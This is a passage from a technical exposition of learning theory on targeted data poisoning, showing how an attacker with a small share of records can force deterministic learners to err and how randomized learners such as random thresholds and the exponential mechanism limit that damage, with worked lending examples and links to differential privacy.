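The formula gives b of about 315 for the bank with 10,000 loans, or 3.1% of the data, and about 3,810 for n = 1,000,000, or 0.38%. Because b grows more slowly than n, the share of the data that the attacker needs falls towards zero as the sample grows. With clean labels, by contrast, an attacker with a tiny share of the data can do only a little damage.

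These figures are for the most resistant rule imaginable, and an attacker needs fewer changes against actual rules. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 500, so about 2,380 changes can force either answer from the majority rule with the same probability of 1 − 1/n. An attacker who accepts a few failures needs only √n changes to shift the count by two standard deviations and make the majority rule wrong 97.7% of the time. That is 1,000 changes in a million tosses, or 100 in 10,000, which is the proportion of bad records the bank faced in the opening example.

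Making the rule more complicated does not help. A learner might try to extract random bits from the data, for instance by predicting 1 whenever the number of ones is odd. But the attacker can compute those bits too, and she can reverse this learner's prediction by changing a single toss.

### Why so few changes reach almost every sample

Talagrand's inequality holds for every set of samples, including ones with no simple description, and its proof is short enough to give for coin tosses. Let A now stand for a set of samples, and let f(x) be the smallest number of tosses that one must change in the sample x to land in A. The claim is that for every t > 0,

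$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{t f(x)}\le\frac{a(t)^n}{\Pr[A]},\qquad a(t)=\frac12+\frac{e^{t}+e^{-t}}{4}.$$

The proof is by induction on n. Suppose the claim holds for n tosses, and add one more toss, ω. Let A_ω be the set of n-toss sequences that belong to A when followed by ω, and let B be the union of A₀ and A₁. We can get from (x, ω) into A either by keeping ω and moving x into A_ω, or by moving x into B and changing ω if necessary, which adds at most one change. By the induction hypothesis, the average of e^(tf) for a given ω is therefore at most the smaller of a(t)ⁿ/Pr[A_ω] and e^t a(t)ⁿ/Pr[B].

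Write g(ω) for the ratio Pr[A_ω]/Pr[B], which is at most 1. Since Pr[A] equals Pr[B] times the average of g, the claim for n + 1 tosses follows if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(e^t,1/g)\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}[g]\le a(t).$$

The left side is largest when the last toss is fair and g equals 1 for one outcome and e^(−t) for the other. Its value is then (1 + e^t)(1 + e^(−t))/4 = a(t), which completes the induction.

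To finish, a comparison of power series shows that a(t) ≤ exp(t²/4). Markov's inequality then gives

$$\Pr[f\ge b]\le\frac{1}{\Pr[A]}\,e^{-tb+nt^2/4},$$

and t = 2b/n turns the right side into e^(−b²/n)/Pr[A]. When A has probability 1/2, this is the bound that the attacker uses. Talagrand also proves a sharper version, which lowers the 3,810 changes to about 3,220.

The inequality implies that a suitable set of changes exists, but it doesn't give a fast way to find one. The search could be slow for a contrived learner. For the majority rule, no search is needed, since the attacker can just change ones to zeros or zeros to ones.

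### "At least 2·OPT" and "close to 1"

Published summaries of this result describe the same attack in different ways. Hanneke and colleagues state it as an adversarial loss of at least 2·OPT plus a term proportional to the attacker's budget. Chornomaz and colleagues write that an attacker can push a deterministic learner's error close to 1. At the tipping point q, the error is close to 1 and OPT is min(q, 1 − q), which is at most 1/2. So 2·OPT is at most 1, and the error is at least 2·OPT up to a term of order 1/n.

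For the majority rule, q is 1/2 and the two statements agree. For the bank that requires 70% repayment, OPT at the tipping point is 0.3 and the error is still close to 1, more than three times OPT. The attack guarantees a factor of at least 2 for any learner's tipping point.

An attacker with more changes to spend can lower OPT and still make the learner fail. Suppose q is at most 1/2, and she wants the true bias to be η′ below it. She picks p = q − η′ and, after the tosses, changes each 0 to a 1 with probability η′/(1 − p). Each toss is now 1 with probability p + η′ = q, so the sample looks exactly like a clean sample from the tipping point, and she continues as before. This disguise takes η′n changes on average, and with probability at least 1 − 1/n it takes no more than η′n + √((n ln n)/2). With a million tosses and η′ = 0.01, that is 10,000 plus about 2,630, and forcing the prediction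 adds 3,810. For about 16,440 changes, or 1.6% of the data, she gets an error of at least 1 − 2/n where OPT is at most 0.49. (If q is below η′, she sets p = 0. If q is above 1/2, she exchanges the roles of 0 and 1.)

In general the error is at least 2·OPT + 2η′ − O(1/n). The majority rule matches this bound for a large sample. If p is more than η away from 1/2, the attacker cannot reverse the majority, and the error is OPT. If p is within η of 1/2, OPT is at least 1/2 − η, so even an error of 1 is at most 2·OPT + 2η. So 2 is the best possible factor for deterministic learners in the coin game. The larger constants in the C·OPT guarantees of the previous section come from having to handle every class at once.

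The factor of 2 also matters when noise is low. Suppose 80% of the bank's applicants have a file whose owners always repay, and the other 20% have a file whose owners repay half the time, so OPT is 0.1. In a sample of a million records, about 200,000 have the uncertain file. If the bank decides each file by majority, the attacker can control the prediction for that file with a few thousand changes. The attacker can then make the bank wrong about nearly all of these applicants, which raises its overall error to about 0.2, twice OPT.

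### Taking the majority of a few random tosses

Hanneke and colleagues left open whether a learner could do better by making random choices. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that it can. In their simple method for the coin, the learner picks about 1/η tosses at random and predicts the majority label among them.

With η = 0.0038, the learner looks at 263 of the million tosses. The attacker can corrupt 3,800 tosses but doesn't know which 263 the learner will pick, so on average one of the picked tosses is corrupted. One corrupted toss changes the majority only if the other 262 are evenly split. Even for a fair coin, the chance of that is about 5%.

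Chornomaz and colleagues give the excess error as O(√η) without a constant, but one can be calculated directly. Let k be the number of tosses picked, and let M(s) be the probability that their majority is 1 when a share s of the data is 1. M is steepest at s = 1/2, where its slope is about √(2k/π). The attacker can move s by at most η, so she can change the probability of either prediction by at most about η√(2k/π).

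The learner also makes mistakes without an attack, because a small sample can have the wrong majority. If p = 1/2 + δ, predicting 0 instead of 1 raises the error by 2δ. The chance of doing so is about Φ(−2δ√k), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The product of the two is never more than about 0.17/√k. Adding the costs gives

$$\text{excess}\;\lesssim\;\frac{0.17}{\sqrt{k}}+0.80\,\eta\sqrt{k},$$

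which is about 0.97√η at k = 1/η. For η = 0.0038 that is 0.06, while the majority of all the tosses has an excess of 0.5 at p = 1/2.

The choice of k trades accuracy on clean data against resistance to attack. With k = 1, the learner copies a single random toss, so the attacker gains only η, but the excess error without an attack can reach 1/8, at p = 1/4 or 3/4. With k close to n, the learner is nearly the ordinary majority rule, which is accurate on clean data but fails under attack.

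Like the subsampling learner of Gao and colleagues, this one works only if the choice of tosses stays secret. An attacker with 3,800 changes who knew the choice could rewrite all 263 chosen tosses.

### Drawing the threshold at random

The majority rule compares the share of ones with a fixed threshold of 1/2. Another way to randomize it is to use all the data but draw the threshold θ uniformly from [1/2 − w, 1/2 + w]. The learner then predicts 1 if the share of ones in the sample it receives is above θ, and 0 otherwise. It always outputs one of the two constant rules, so it is a proper learner. The error bound below is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

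Take n large enough that the share of ones in the clean sample is practically p, and consider first what the random threshold costs when nobody attacks. By symmetry, suppose p = 1/2 + δ with δ ≥ 0. If δ is above w, the threshold is always below p and the learner always predicts the better label. Otherwise it predicts the worse label when θ lands between 1/2 + δ and 1/2 + w, which has probability (w − δ)/(2w). Each time, the expected error rises by 2δ. The clean excess is therefore

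$$2\delta\cdot\frac{w-\delta}{2w}=\frac{\delta(w-\delta)}{w}\le\frac{w}{4},$$

with equality at δ = w/2.

Now add the attacker. If the test label is 1, she lowers the share of ones by η, and this changes the prediction only if θ lies between p − η and p. If the test label is 0, she raises the share by η, and this changes the prediction only if θ lies between p and p + η. Each of these intervals has length η, and θ is uniform over a range of length 2w, so in either case her chance of changing the prediction is at most η/(2w). In total,

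$$\text{excess}\le\frac{w}{4}+\frac{\eta}{2w}.$$

A wide range for θ makes the learner less accurate, and a narrow range makes it easier to attack. The sum is smallest at w = √(2η), where the two terms are equal and

$$\text{excess}\le\sqrt{\eta/2}.$$

For η = 0.0038, w is about 0.087, so the learner draws its threshold between 41.3% and 58.7%. The excess is at most about 0.044 for every p, whereas a fixed threshold of 1/2 has an excess of about 0.5 at p = 1/2. This choice of w requires η to be at most 1/8 so that the threshold stays between 0 and 1.

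The assumption of a large sample matters little here. The bound on the attacker's gain holds for any share of ones in the clean sample. The clean excess depends on how far that share is from p, but with a million tosses the difference adds at most about 0.0005.

Drawing θ uniformly keeps the arithmetic simple, but a bell-shaped density with its peak at 1/2 can do slightly better. It can be chosen to make the excess the same for every bias in the range. For small η, this lowers the bound from √(η/2) to about √(η/π), which is 0.035 in the example. Only the constant improves, because no learner can avoid an excess of order √η, as a later section shows.

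Barreno and colleagues left open how much to randomize a boundary. For a single coin, the calculation shows that the learner should spread the threshold over a range proportional to the square root of the attacker's budget.

### An attacker who sees the threshold

The random threshold keeps its guarantee even when the attacker can see θ before she changes the data. Suppose the test label is 1. Without seeing θ, her best attack is to change ηn ones to zeros, because a lower share of ones makes a prediction of 0 more likely. Seeing θ does not help her, because she can succeed only when lowering the share by η takes it to θ or below, and the same attack would then succeed without seeing θ. If the test label is 0, the same argument applies to raising the share. So the private and public losses are equal for every n and every p.

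Once θ is known, the learner has a tipping point very close to θ. But the attacker fixed p before the learner drew θ, so she has to rely on chance for θ to land near p.

In the example, the chance that θ lands within η of p is at most 2η/(2w), or about 4.4%. When it does, the learner is wrong every time. If θ is just below p, for instance, the learner predicts 1 from clean data. That prediction is wrong when the label is 0, and the attacker can reverse it when the label is 1. In all other draws, the attacker cannot change the prediction.

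The bound of 0.044 averages over these two cases, so it may not reassure a bank that draws θ once and keeps it for years. If the draw was unlucky, every applicant with this file is a possible target until the bank draws again. A reused threshold can also leak, and if an attacker can then influence who applies to the bank, p is no longer fixed before θ is drawn.

Using the random bits to set a threshold, instead of to choose which tosses to read, removes most of the need to keep them secret. The two learners can have similar excess errors when the attacker can't see the bits, but only the random threshold still works when the attacker can. Chornomaz and colleagues generalize this threshold to prove that any learner with private randomness has a counterpart with the same guarantee under public randomness.

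### The same device in research on replication

Researchers had already used random thresholds to get consistent answers from untampered data. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) call an algorithm ρ-reproducible if two runs on separate samples from the same distribution, using the same random bits, give identical outputs with probability at least 1 − ρ. One of their algorithms lists every item that makes up at least a share v of a population. With a fixed cut-off at v, an item whose true share is almost exactly v would appear in some runs and not in others, so the algorithm draws its cut-off at random from [v − ε, v + ε].

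*Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a random threshold to decide whether a coin's bias is at most p₀ or at least q₀. The standard method compares the observed share of ones with a threshold drawn at random between p₀ and q₀. The shares in two clean samples of m tosses typically differ by about 1/√m. The runs disagree only if the threshold falls between the two shares, which happens with probability roughly 1/√m divided by q₀ − p₀. Reducing this probability to ρ takes on the order of 1/(ρ²(q₀ − p₀)²) tosses.

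The calculation for poisoning is nearly the same, with the attacker's share η in place of the sampling error 1/√m. Unlike the sampling error, η does not shrink as the sample grows.

Randomness is necessary here for the same reason as in the coin game. If a deterministic test answers "low" for a coin that always lands on 0 and "high" for one that always lands on 1, then at some bias in between it gives each answer with probability 1/2, so two independent runs disagree half the time. The random bits also have to be public, since a second research team can reproduce a result only if it knows the bits the first team used.

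Hopkins and colleagues also use the fact that a random threshold usually lands far from the true bias. Their algorithm checks its estimate as the tosses come in and stops once the estimate is clearly on one side of the threshold. The expected number of tosses then grows like 1/ρ, although the worst case still grows like 1/ρ². Stopping early does not help against a poisoner, because the number of tosses does not limit the learner in that setting.

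### The price of the random threshold

For some coins, the random threshold is no better than a fixed one. The table gives the error under attack, calculated directly, for a million tosses and 3,800 changes. The last row is for a learner that ignores the data and predicts by tossing its own fair coin, using random bits the attacker cannot see.

| Learner | p = 0.50 | p = 0.54 | p = 0.60 | Largest excess over all p |
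|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule, no attack (OPT) | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold at 1/2 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| Majority of 263 random tosses, choice hidden | 0.549 | 0.489 | 0.400 | 0.054 |
| Random threshold, w = 0.087 | 0.522 | 0.503 | 0.400 | 0.044 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

At p = 0.54, the fixed threshold is as good as the best rule, because 3,800 changes cannot overturn a majority that exceeds half by 40,000. The random threshold does slightly worse than guessing. Its error is 1/2 + w/4 − δ²/w for δ up to about w, so it beats guessing only when p is more than w/2, or about 4.4 percentage points, away from 1/2. At p = 0.60, the bias is outside the threshold's range by more than η, so the attack has no effect.

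A bank may not need a random threshold. The fixed threshold fails only if p is within about 0.4 percentage points of 1/2, and nobody chose the borrowers' repayment rate to defeat the bank's learner. If p were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, it would fall in that range about 4% of the time. For a single file, a bank that trusts such an assumption can keep the fixed threshold and will usually do better with it.

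The case for randomizing is stronger when the bank cannot make that assumption. A lender may serve many groups of borrowers, some with repayment rates close to the cutoff, and the people who most want to change a decision are likely to be in those groups. In the earlier two-file example, 20% of applicants have a file whose owners repay half the time, and a fixed threshold raises the bank's error from 0.1 to about 0.2. Suppose the bank instead draws a random threshold for that file. The attacker can concentrate her 3,800 changes on its 200,000 records, a budget of 1.9%, and the bank should choose w to match. The excess error on those applicants is then at most √(0.019/2), or about 0.097. This adds at most 0.02 to the bank's overall error.

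## A randomized proper learner for a finite class

Suppose a bank's analysts have written 1,000 candidate scoring rules, and the bank must pick one using a million records, of which an attacker may have replaced 100. Because the labels are noisy, any deterministic way of picking has a point at which changing a few records changes the rule it picks. Chornomaz and colleagues instead have the bank draw a rule at random, with higher probability for rules that make fewer training errors.

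### Why a random subsample is not enough

For a single coin, taking the majority of about 1/η random tosses was enough. The analogous method for a finite class, which runs an ordinary learner (such as one that outputs the rule with the fewest errors) on about 1/η random records, can fail badly. A corrupted toss changes a majority only if the other tosses are tied, but a learner that chooses among many rules may have no such protection.

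Suppose there are a million possible files, all equally common, and none of the borrowers repay. The class H contains the rule "reject everybody" and, for each file, a rule that approves that file alone. The attacker replaces 100 of the million records with copies of her file, labelled as repaid. With η = 0.0001 the bank trains on 10,000 random records, and with probability 63% these include at least one planted copy. When they do, they rarely also include a genuine record of her file, so the only rule that fits them perfectly is the one that approves her. The bank wrongly approves her almost 63% of the time, although OPT is zero.

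A smaller subsample contains fewer planted records but makes the learner less accurate, the same trade-off as in Gao and colleagues' learner. For a class of m rules, the best compromise gives an excess error of order (η log m)^(1/3), where log is the natural logarithm. With a million rules that is about 0.11, ignoring constants. The method of Chornomaz and colleagues achieves order √(η log m), which is about 0.037. They know of no natural learner that, run on a subsample, is as resilient as a majority vote, but they do not prove that every learner fails on a subsample.

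### Drawing a rule by its training error

Their learner uses all the data. Given a sample S, it outputs each hypothesis h in H with probability

$$\Pr[A(S)=h]=\frac{e^{-tL_S(h)}}{W(S)},\qquad W(S)=\sum_{g\in H}e^{-tL_S(g)}.$$

This method is the exponential mechanism. The number t sets how strongly the learner prefers rules with low training error, and Chornomaz and colleagues use

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{\eta}}.$$

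At t = 0 every rule is equally likely, so the attacker has no influence, but the learner also ignores the data. When t is very large, the learner almost always outputs the rule with the lowest training error, so it is nearly deterministic and can fail in the same way as the majority rule in the coin game.

For the bank with 1,000 rules, t is about 263. A rule with a training error one percentage point higher than another's is about 14 times less likely to be drawn, and a gap of five points makes it about 500,000 times less likely. The attacker can move any rule's training error by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes its weight by less than 3%. In the example with a million files, t is about 372, and the 100 planted records raise the weight of the rule that approves the attacker by about 4% relative to the others. Her chance of approval stays at about one in a million.

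With two constant rules, the exponential mechanism is a random threshold of the kind described in the previous section. If a share s of the tosses are ones, the learner predicts 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t(2s-1)}}.$$

A learner that compares s with a threshold drawn from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on 1/2 has the same probabilities. For η = 0.0038, t is about 13.5, and a direct calculation for a large sample bounds the excess error by 0.046, compared with 0.044 for the uniform threshold.

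Chornomaz and colleagues arrived at the mechanism from the subsampled majority. They observe that the subsampled majority picks each constant rule with probability roughly proportional to the exponential of a negative multiple of its squared error. They then drop the square, which makes no difference for a coin because the errors of the two rules add up to 1, so the difference between the squared errors equals the difference between the errors.

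### Three steps to a guarantee

The proof first bounds the cost of drawing at random. Let h be the rule that the learner draws from a given sample S. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(h)]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL_S(h)}\big]=\sum_{g\in H}e^{tL_S(g)}\,\frac{e^{-tL_S(g)}}{W(S)}=\frac{m}{W(S)}.$$

The sum W(S) is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the rule with the lowest training error. Taking logarithms gives

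$$\mathbb{E}[L_S(h)]\le\min_{g\in H}L_S(g)+\frac{\log m}{t}.$$

At t = 263, the expected training error is within 0.026 of the lowest in the class. A single draw could be worse, but the chance that its training error exceeds the lowest by g or more is at most m·e^(−tg), which is 0.2% for a gap of five percentage points.

The second step limits what the attacker can do. Let S′ differ from S in at most ηn records. Every rule's training error then changes by at most η, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), and so does their sum W. Each selection probability is a weight divided by W, which gives

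$$e^{-2t\eta}\Pr[A(S')=h]\le\Pr[A(S)=h]\le e^{2t\eta}\Pr[A(S')=h].$$

For the bank, 2tη is about 0.053, so no rule's probability changes by more than about 5.4% of its value.

The third step turns this into a bound on the prediction. For each rule, the two probabilities differ by at most 1 − e^(−2tη) times the larger of the two, which is at most 2tη times the larger. The larger probabilities add up to at most 2, so the differences add up to at most 4tη. The probability of predicting 1 at any input x therefore changes by at most

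$$4t\eta=4\sqrt{\eta\log m}.$$

λ also depends on how a learner reuses its random bits, so Chornomaz and colleagues prove the stability bound for a second learner. It predicts with the same probabilities as the proper learner but couples its predictions across samples, as a later section explains. The second learner is improper, but private adversarial loss depends only on the probabilities, so the resulting bound on adversarial loss also holds for the proper learner.

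What remains is the difference between training error and population error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that one rule's two errors differ by more than a given amount, and adding up these chances covers all m rules at once. On average over clean samples, the largest difference is at most 2√(log(2m)/n). Chornomaz and colleagues use this twice, once for the rule the learner draws and once for the best rule. Their full result (Proposition 6) is that for every distribution and every n,

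$$\lambda\le4\sqrt{\eta\log m},\qquad \text{clean excess}\le\sqrt{\eta\log m}+4\sqrt{\frac{\log 2m}{n}}.$$

The excess error under attack is at most the sum of the two, or 5√(η log m) + 4√(log(2m)/n). For the bank, the first term is 0.131 and the second is 0.011, so the bound is about 0.14. If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 20% of applicants, the attacker cannot raise the learner's error above about 34%.

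The factor of 4 in the stability bound is larger than necessary. The odds of predicting 1 at x are the total weight of the rules that predict 1 there divided by the total weight of those that predict 0. The attacker can raise one total by a factor of at most e^(tη) and lower the other by the same factor, so she changes the odds by a factor of at most e^(2tη). This moves the probability by at most tη/2, which is an eighth of the published bound. The underlying property is called "bounded range" in privacy research. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) lists it as a second guarantee of the exponential mechanism, alongside the usual one.

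With this smaller constant, the attacker's gain and the error added by the random draw sum to log m/t + tη/2. The sum is smallest at t = √(2 log m/η), or about 372, where it equals √(2η log m), or 0.037. This direct calculation holds for every value of OPT.

### One record and a hundred records

The usual guarantee in that research is differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a computation's output. A learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one training record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. For the exponential mechanism, replacing one record changes each training error by at most 1/n, so the argument in the second step gives ε = 2t/n.

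Replacing one record changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so an attacker who replaces k records changes them by a factor of at most e^(kε). This property is called group privacy. With k = ηn and ε = 2t/n, the bound is e^(2tη), as before.

A bank that already trains with differential privacy may still have little protection against poisoning. At ε = 1, a common choice for privacy, 100 poisoned records could change a probability by a factor of up to e^100, which is too loose a bound to be useful. A defence against poisoning needs ε to be small even after it is multiplied by ηn, the number of poisoned records. At t = 263 and a million records, ε is about 0.0005.

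The mechanism comes from work on auctions. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar wanted to set prices from customers' bids. A bidder with little influence on the price has little to gain by lying. They also noted that mechanisms that limit each bidder's influence automatically resist coalitions of bidders, and an attacker who controls 100 records is in the same position as a coalition of 100.

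A year later, *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) applied the mechanism to learning, scoring each hypothesis by minus its number of training errors. The paper proved that any finite class is privately learnable with noisy labels from a number of examples that grows with log m. The mechanism is still used for learning, and *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) describes it as a private counterpart of choosing the rule with the lowest training error.

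Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, made the connection to poisoning explicit. Their attacker knows the data and the algorithm but not the random bits, and may target a chosen set of test items. They proved that changing k records can multiply the learner's expected loss on those items by at most e^(kε). They also attacked two kinds of private learner, using stochastic gradient descent to find harmful training records. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough records, but they did less damage than the bound allows. The bound may be loose, or stronger attacks may exist.

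An attacker who targets one input cares only about the prediction there, so only that prediction has to be private, not the whole model. Dagan and Feldman (2019) studied two guarantees for single predictions in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*. Under uniform stability, replacing one record changes the probability of a prediction by at most γ. Under private prediction, it changes that probability by at most a factor of e^ε. They converted the first guarantee into the second by flipping each prediction with a small probability α. Both labels then have probability at least α, so a small absolute change is also a small relative one. The flipping adds at most α to the error.

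Dagan and Feldman's result on stability already implies the rate for poisoning. They learn any class of VC dimension d with excess error α from about d/(γα) + d/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors. An attacker who replaces ηn records changes a prediction's probability by at most γηn. To keep this change at α, set γ = α/(ηn). The first term becomes dηn/α², which is at most n when α ≥ √(dη), whatever n is. At α = √(dη), the second term requires n ≥ 1/η. Dagan and Feldman did not make this calculation, and remarked only that their guarantees give "some level of protection" against targeted poisoning. Chornomaz and colleagues, who cite Dagan and Feldman's method as similar to their own, analyzed poisoning and proved a nearly matching lower bound.

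### A bound that falls with OPT

The published bound for a finite class is the same at every OPT, although an attacker should find it harder to cause errors when the best rules rarely err. The second step of the proof gives a bound that reflects this. Fix a clean sample S and a test example (x, y), and add up the probabilities of all the rules that are wrong about x. No replacement within the budget can increase this sum by a factor of more than e^(2tη). Averaging over S and (x, y) gives

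$$\text{adversarial loss}\le e^{2t\eta}\cdot\text{clean loss}.$$

This applies the theorem of Ma and colleagues to the exponential mechanism and one random target. The rates and numbers in the rest of this section are direct calculations from the published lemmas, not published theorems.

The clean loss is at most OPT + log m/t + 2√(log(2m)/n). The sampling term appears only once here, because the lowest training error is on average no higher than OPT. For small tη, the excess error under attack is then roughly

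$$2t\eta\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\frac{\log m}{t}+2\sqrt{\frac{\log 2m}{n}}.$$

The first two terms are equal at t = √(log m/(2η·OPT)), where their sum is 2√(2·OPT·η log m). If OPT is so small that this t exceeds 1/(2η), t = 1/(2η) is a better choice, because e^(2tη) grows quickly beyond that point. Together, the two cases give an excess of order √(OPT·η log m) + η log m, plus the sampling term.

For the bank with 1,000 rules and OPT = 0.2, the new bound on the excess error is 0.044 with t left at 263, compared with the published 0.14. Tuning t lowers the bound only slightly, to 0.041 at the best t of about 400. Most of the improvement at this OPT comes from better constants rather than from the dependence on OPT. The bound √(2η log m) from the odds argument does not depend on OPT, and the tuned bound improves on it only when OPT is below about 1/4.

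Now suppose OPT = 0 and t = 1/(2η) = 5,000. The factor e^(2tη) is e, or about 2.7, and (log m)/t is 0.0014. The sampling term is now the largest, at 0.0055, and the bound on the adversarial loss is 0.019.

The sampling term is this large only because the proof allows for the worst gap between training and population error among all 1,000 rules. A slightly different use of Jensen's inequality removes most of it. Let

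$$t'=n\big(1-e^{-t/n}\big),$$

which is just below t when t is much smaller than n. Because the records are independent, the average of e^(−tL_S(g)) over clean samples is at most e^(−t′L_D(g)) for each rule g. For a fixed S, Jensen's inequality gives

$$t'\,\mathbb{E}[L_D(h)]\le\log\sum_{g\in H}e^{t'L_D(g)-tL_S(g)}-\log W(S).$$

Now average over S. Each of the m terms in the sum has an average of at most 1, so the first part contributes at most log m. Since W(S) is at least the weight of the best rule in H, the second part contributes at most t·OPT. Therefore

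$$\text{clean loss}\le\frac{t\cdot\mathrm{OPT}+\log m}{t'}.$$

With a million records, t and t′ differ by less than 0.3% even at t = 5,000. Multiplying by e^(2tη) gives the table's bounds on excess error for 1,000 rules and 100 bad records in a million.

| OPT | Best t | Excess error at the best t | Excess error at t = 263 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.0038 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 3,363 | 0.0050 | 0.028 |
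| 0.01 | 1,545 | 0.0097 | 0.028 |
| 0.05 | 765 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 399 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

The choice of t hardly affects the bound at OPT = 0.2, but at OPT = 0 the right t lowers it by a factor of about seven.

### When to use a vote instead

If the bank believes its labels are clean, it can use either this learner or the deterministic vote. With the best number of blocks, the vote has a bound of 16ηd. A class of 1,000 rules has a VC dimension of at most 9, because labelling ten inputs in every possible way takes 1,024 rules. At d = 9, the vote's bound is 0.014, compared with 0.0038 for the random draw. The vote's bound falls below the random draw's at d = 1 or 2, where it is 0.0016 or 0.0032. In general, the vote has the better bound when d is much smaller than log m, and it also works for infinite classes.

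With the vote, the bank does not have to keep random bits secret, and an auditor who retrains on the same records gets the same decisions. The vote is also easier to run if the class is large and has a fast learner. If the labels are clean and the bank does not need a single rule from H, these practical advantages will often outweigh a difference between two small bounds.

With noisy labels, the choice between a random draw and a deterministic learner depends on how OPT compares with η log m. The 2·OPT lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee an excess below OPT. In the table, the random draw's excess falls below OPT when OPT reaches about 1%, or roughly 14η log m. When OPT is smaller, even an ideal random draw improves little on a deterministic learner that achieves 2·OPT.

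However, no known deterministic learner comes close to 2·OPT at the bank's scale. The vote's guarantee with explicit constants was 90·OPT + 630ηd, and at d = 9 the second term alone is 0.57. The vote therefore has no useful guarantee for this bank once labels are noisy. At an OPT of 5% or 20%, which is more typical of lending, only the random draw has one.

Randomization helps less against attackers who do not know the test point. In the malicious-noise model, the attacker rewrites a randomly selected share η of the examples. Blanc found that the best possible error in this model is half as large for randomized hypotheses as for deterministic ones. Both errors vanish as η goes to zero, whereas the excess error of deterministic learners under targeted poisoning with noisy labels does not.

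### Choosing t without knowing η or OPT

The formulas for t require the bank to know the attacker's budget, which it can only estimate. A corollary by Ma and colleagues shows that the attacker must change at least (log 2)/ε records to double the probability of a mistake on a given applicant. That is 1,319 records at t = 263, but only 70 at t = 5,000. A larger t therefore gives a better bound if the estimate is right, but the bound weakens faster if the attacker's budget is larger than estimated.

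Suppose the bank plans for 100 bad records and the attacker has 1,000. At t = 263, the odds argument still limits the excess error to about 0.16, though the bank could have had a limit of about 0.12 if it had planned for 1,000. At t = 5,000, the factor e^(2tη) is e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless.

Underestimating OPT also does more harm than overestimating it. If the bank sets t to 5,000 because it believes OPT is zero, but OPT is 0.2, its bound on the excess error is about 0.25. If it uses t = 399 and OPT is zero, the bound is 0.019, which is five times the best available but still small. A bank that is unsure should therefore use a smaller t, and the published choice is a reasonable default because it doesn't depend on OPT.

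The proofs above assume that t is the same for S and S′, so they don't apply if the bank sets t by estimating OPT from the training data. The estimate would be quite accurate, since the attacker can move the lowest training error by at most η, but t would then depend on the poisoned sample. It would be safer to set t from records the attacker cannot have touched, such as an older audited set, or to fix it before looking at the data.

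### Drawing from a large class

With 1,000 rules and a million records, computing all the training errors takes a billion predictions, which a modern computer can easily make. The learner can then draw a rule without computing W(S). It adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score −tL_S(h) and picks the rule with the highest total. This procedure selects each rule with exactly the required probability.

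Increasing m affects the error only mildly. Going from a thousand rules to a million doubles log m and raises the published bound by a factor of about 1.4. But the computation grows in proportion to m. A grid with ten possible weights for each of 20 features contains 10²⁰ scoring rules, too many for the learner to score one by one. *What Can We Learn Privately?* points out that the mechanism may not run in polynomial time unless the class has polynomial size.

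*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) gives an efficient way to do exponential sampling when the rules have continuous parameters and the loss is convex in those parameters and not too steep. The share of wrong predictions is not convex in the weights of a scoring rule. A bank could replace it with a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, but the guarantee would then apply to that loss, not to the share of wrong predictions.

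Rounding is another concern when the weights differ enormously. At t = 5,000, a rule with a training error of 0.5 has a weight of e^(−2500), which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy attacks that exploit inexact arithmetic and notes that the resulting privacy loss is hard to bound. Rounding matters less for a defence against poisoning, because a tiny change in the probability of a prediction adds at most that amount to the adversarial loss. The bank should still subtract the lowest training error from all the others before taking exponentials, so that the best rule has weight 1 and the weights cannot all round to zero.

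No such precaution helps when the class is infinite. Even the income cut-offs, whose VC dimension is only 1, form an infinite class if the cut-off can be any number, and a bound that contains log m then guarantees nothing.

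## Extending the learner to infinite classes

With infinitely many rules, the exponential mechanism is not defined. Every rule has a weight of at least e^(−t), so the weights add up to infinity.

Every class is finite on a computer, but it can still be too large to use. A bank that stores ten weights in 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰ scoring rules, which makes log m 222. With 100 bad records in a million, the finite-class bound √(2η log m) is then 0.21. The bound gets worse with every extra bit of precision, and no bank can evaluate 10⁹⁶ rules, so it needs a much shorter list.

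A list of rules fixed in advance will not work. Suppose the bank's list contains only income cut-offs at whole thousands. If most applicants earn between 40,000 and 41,000, every rule on the list gives nearly all of them the same prediction, although a cut-off at 40,500 might separate those who repay from those who default. The attacker chooses the distribution and could choose this one. Chornomaz and colleagues therefore build the list from the data.

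### Covers

An ε-cover of H is a set of rules from H in which every h in H has a close substitute h′:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$

The substitute errs only where h errs or where the two disagree, so the best rule in an ε-cover has population error at most OPT + ε.

Two income cut-offs disagree only about applicants whose incomes lie between them. If incomes vary continuously, every cut-off is within one percentile of one of the 50 cut-offs at the 1st, 3rd, 5th, …, 99th percentiles, so these 50 form a 0.01-cover. The exponential mechanism then has to choose among only 50 rules, and log 50 is about 3.9.

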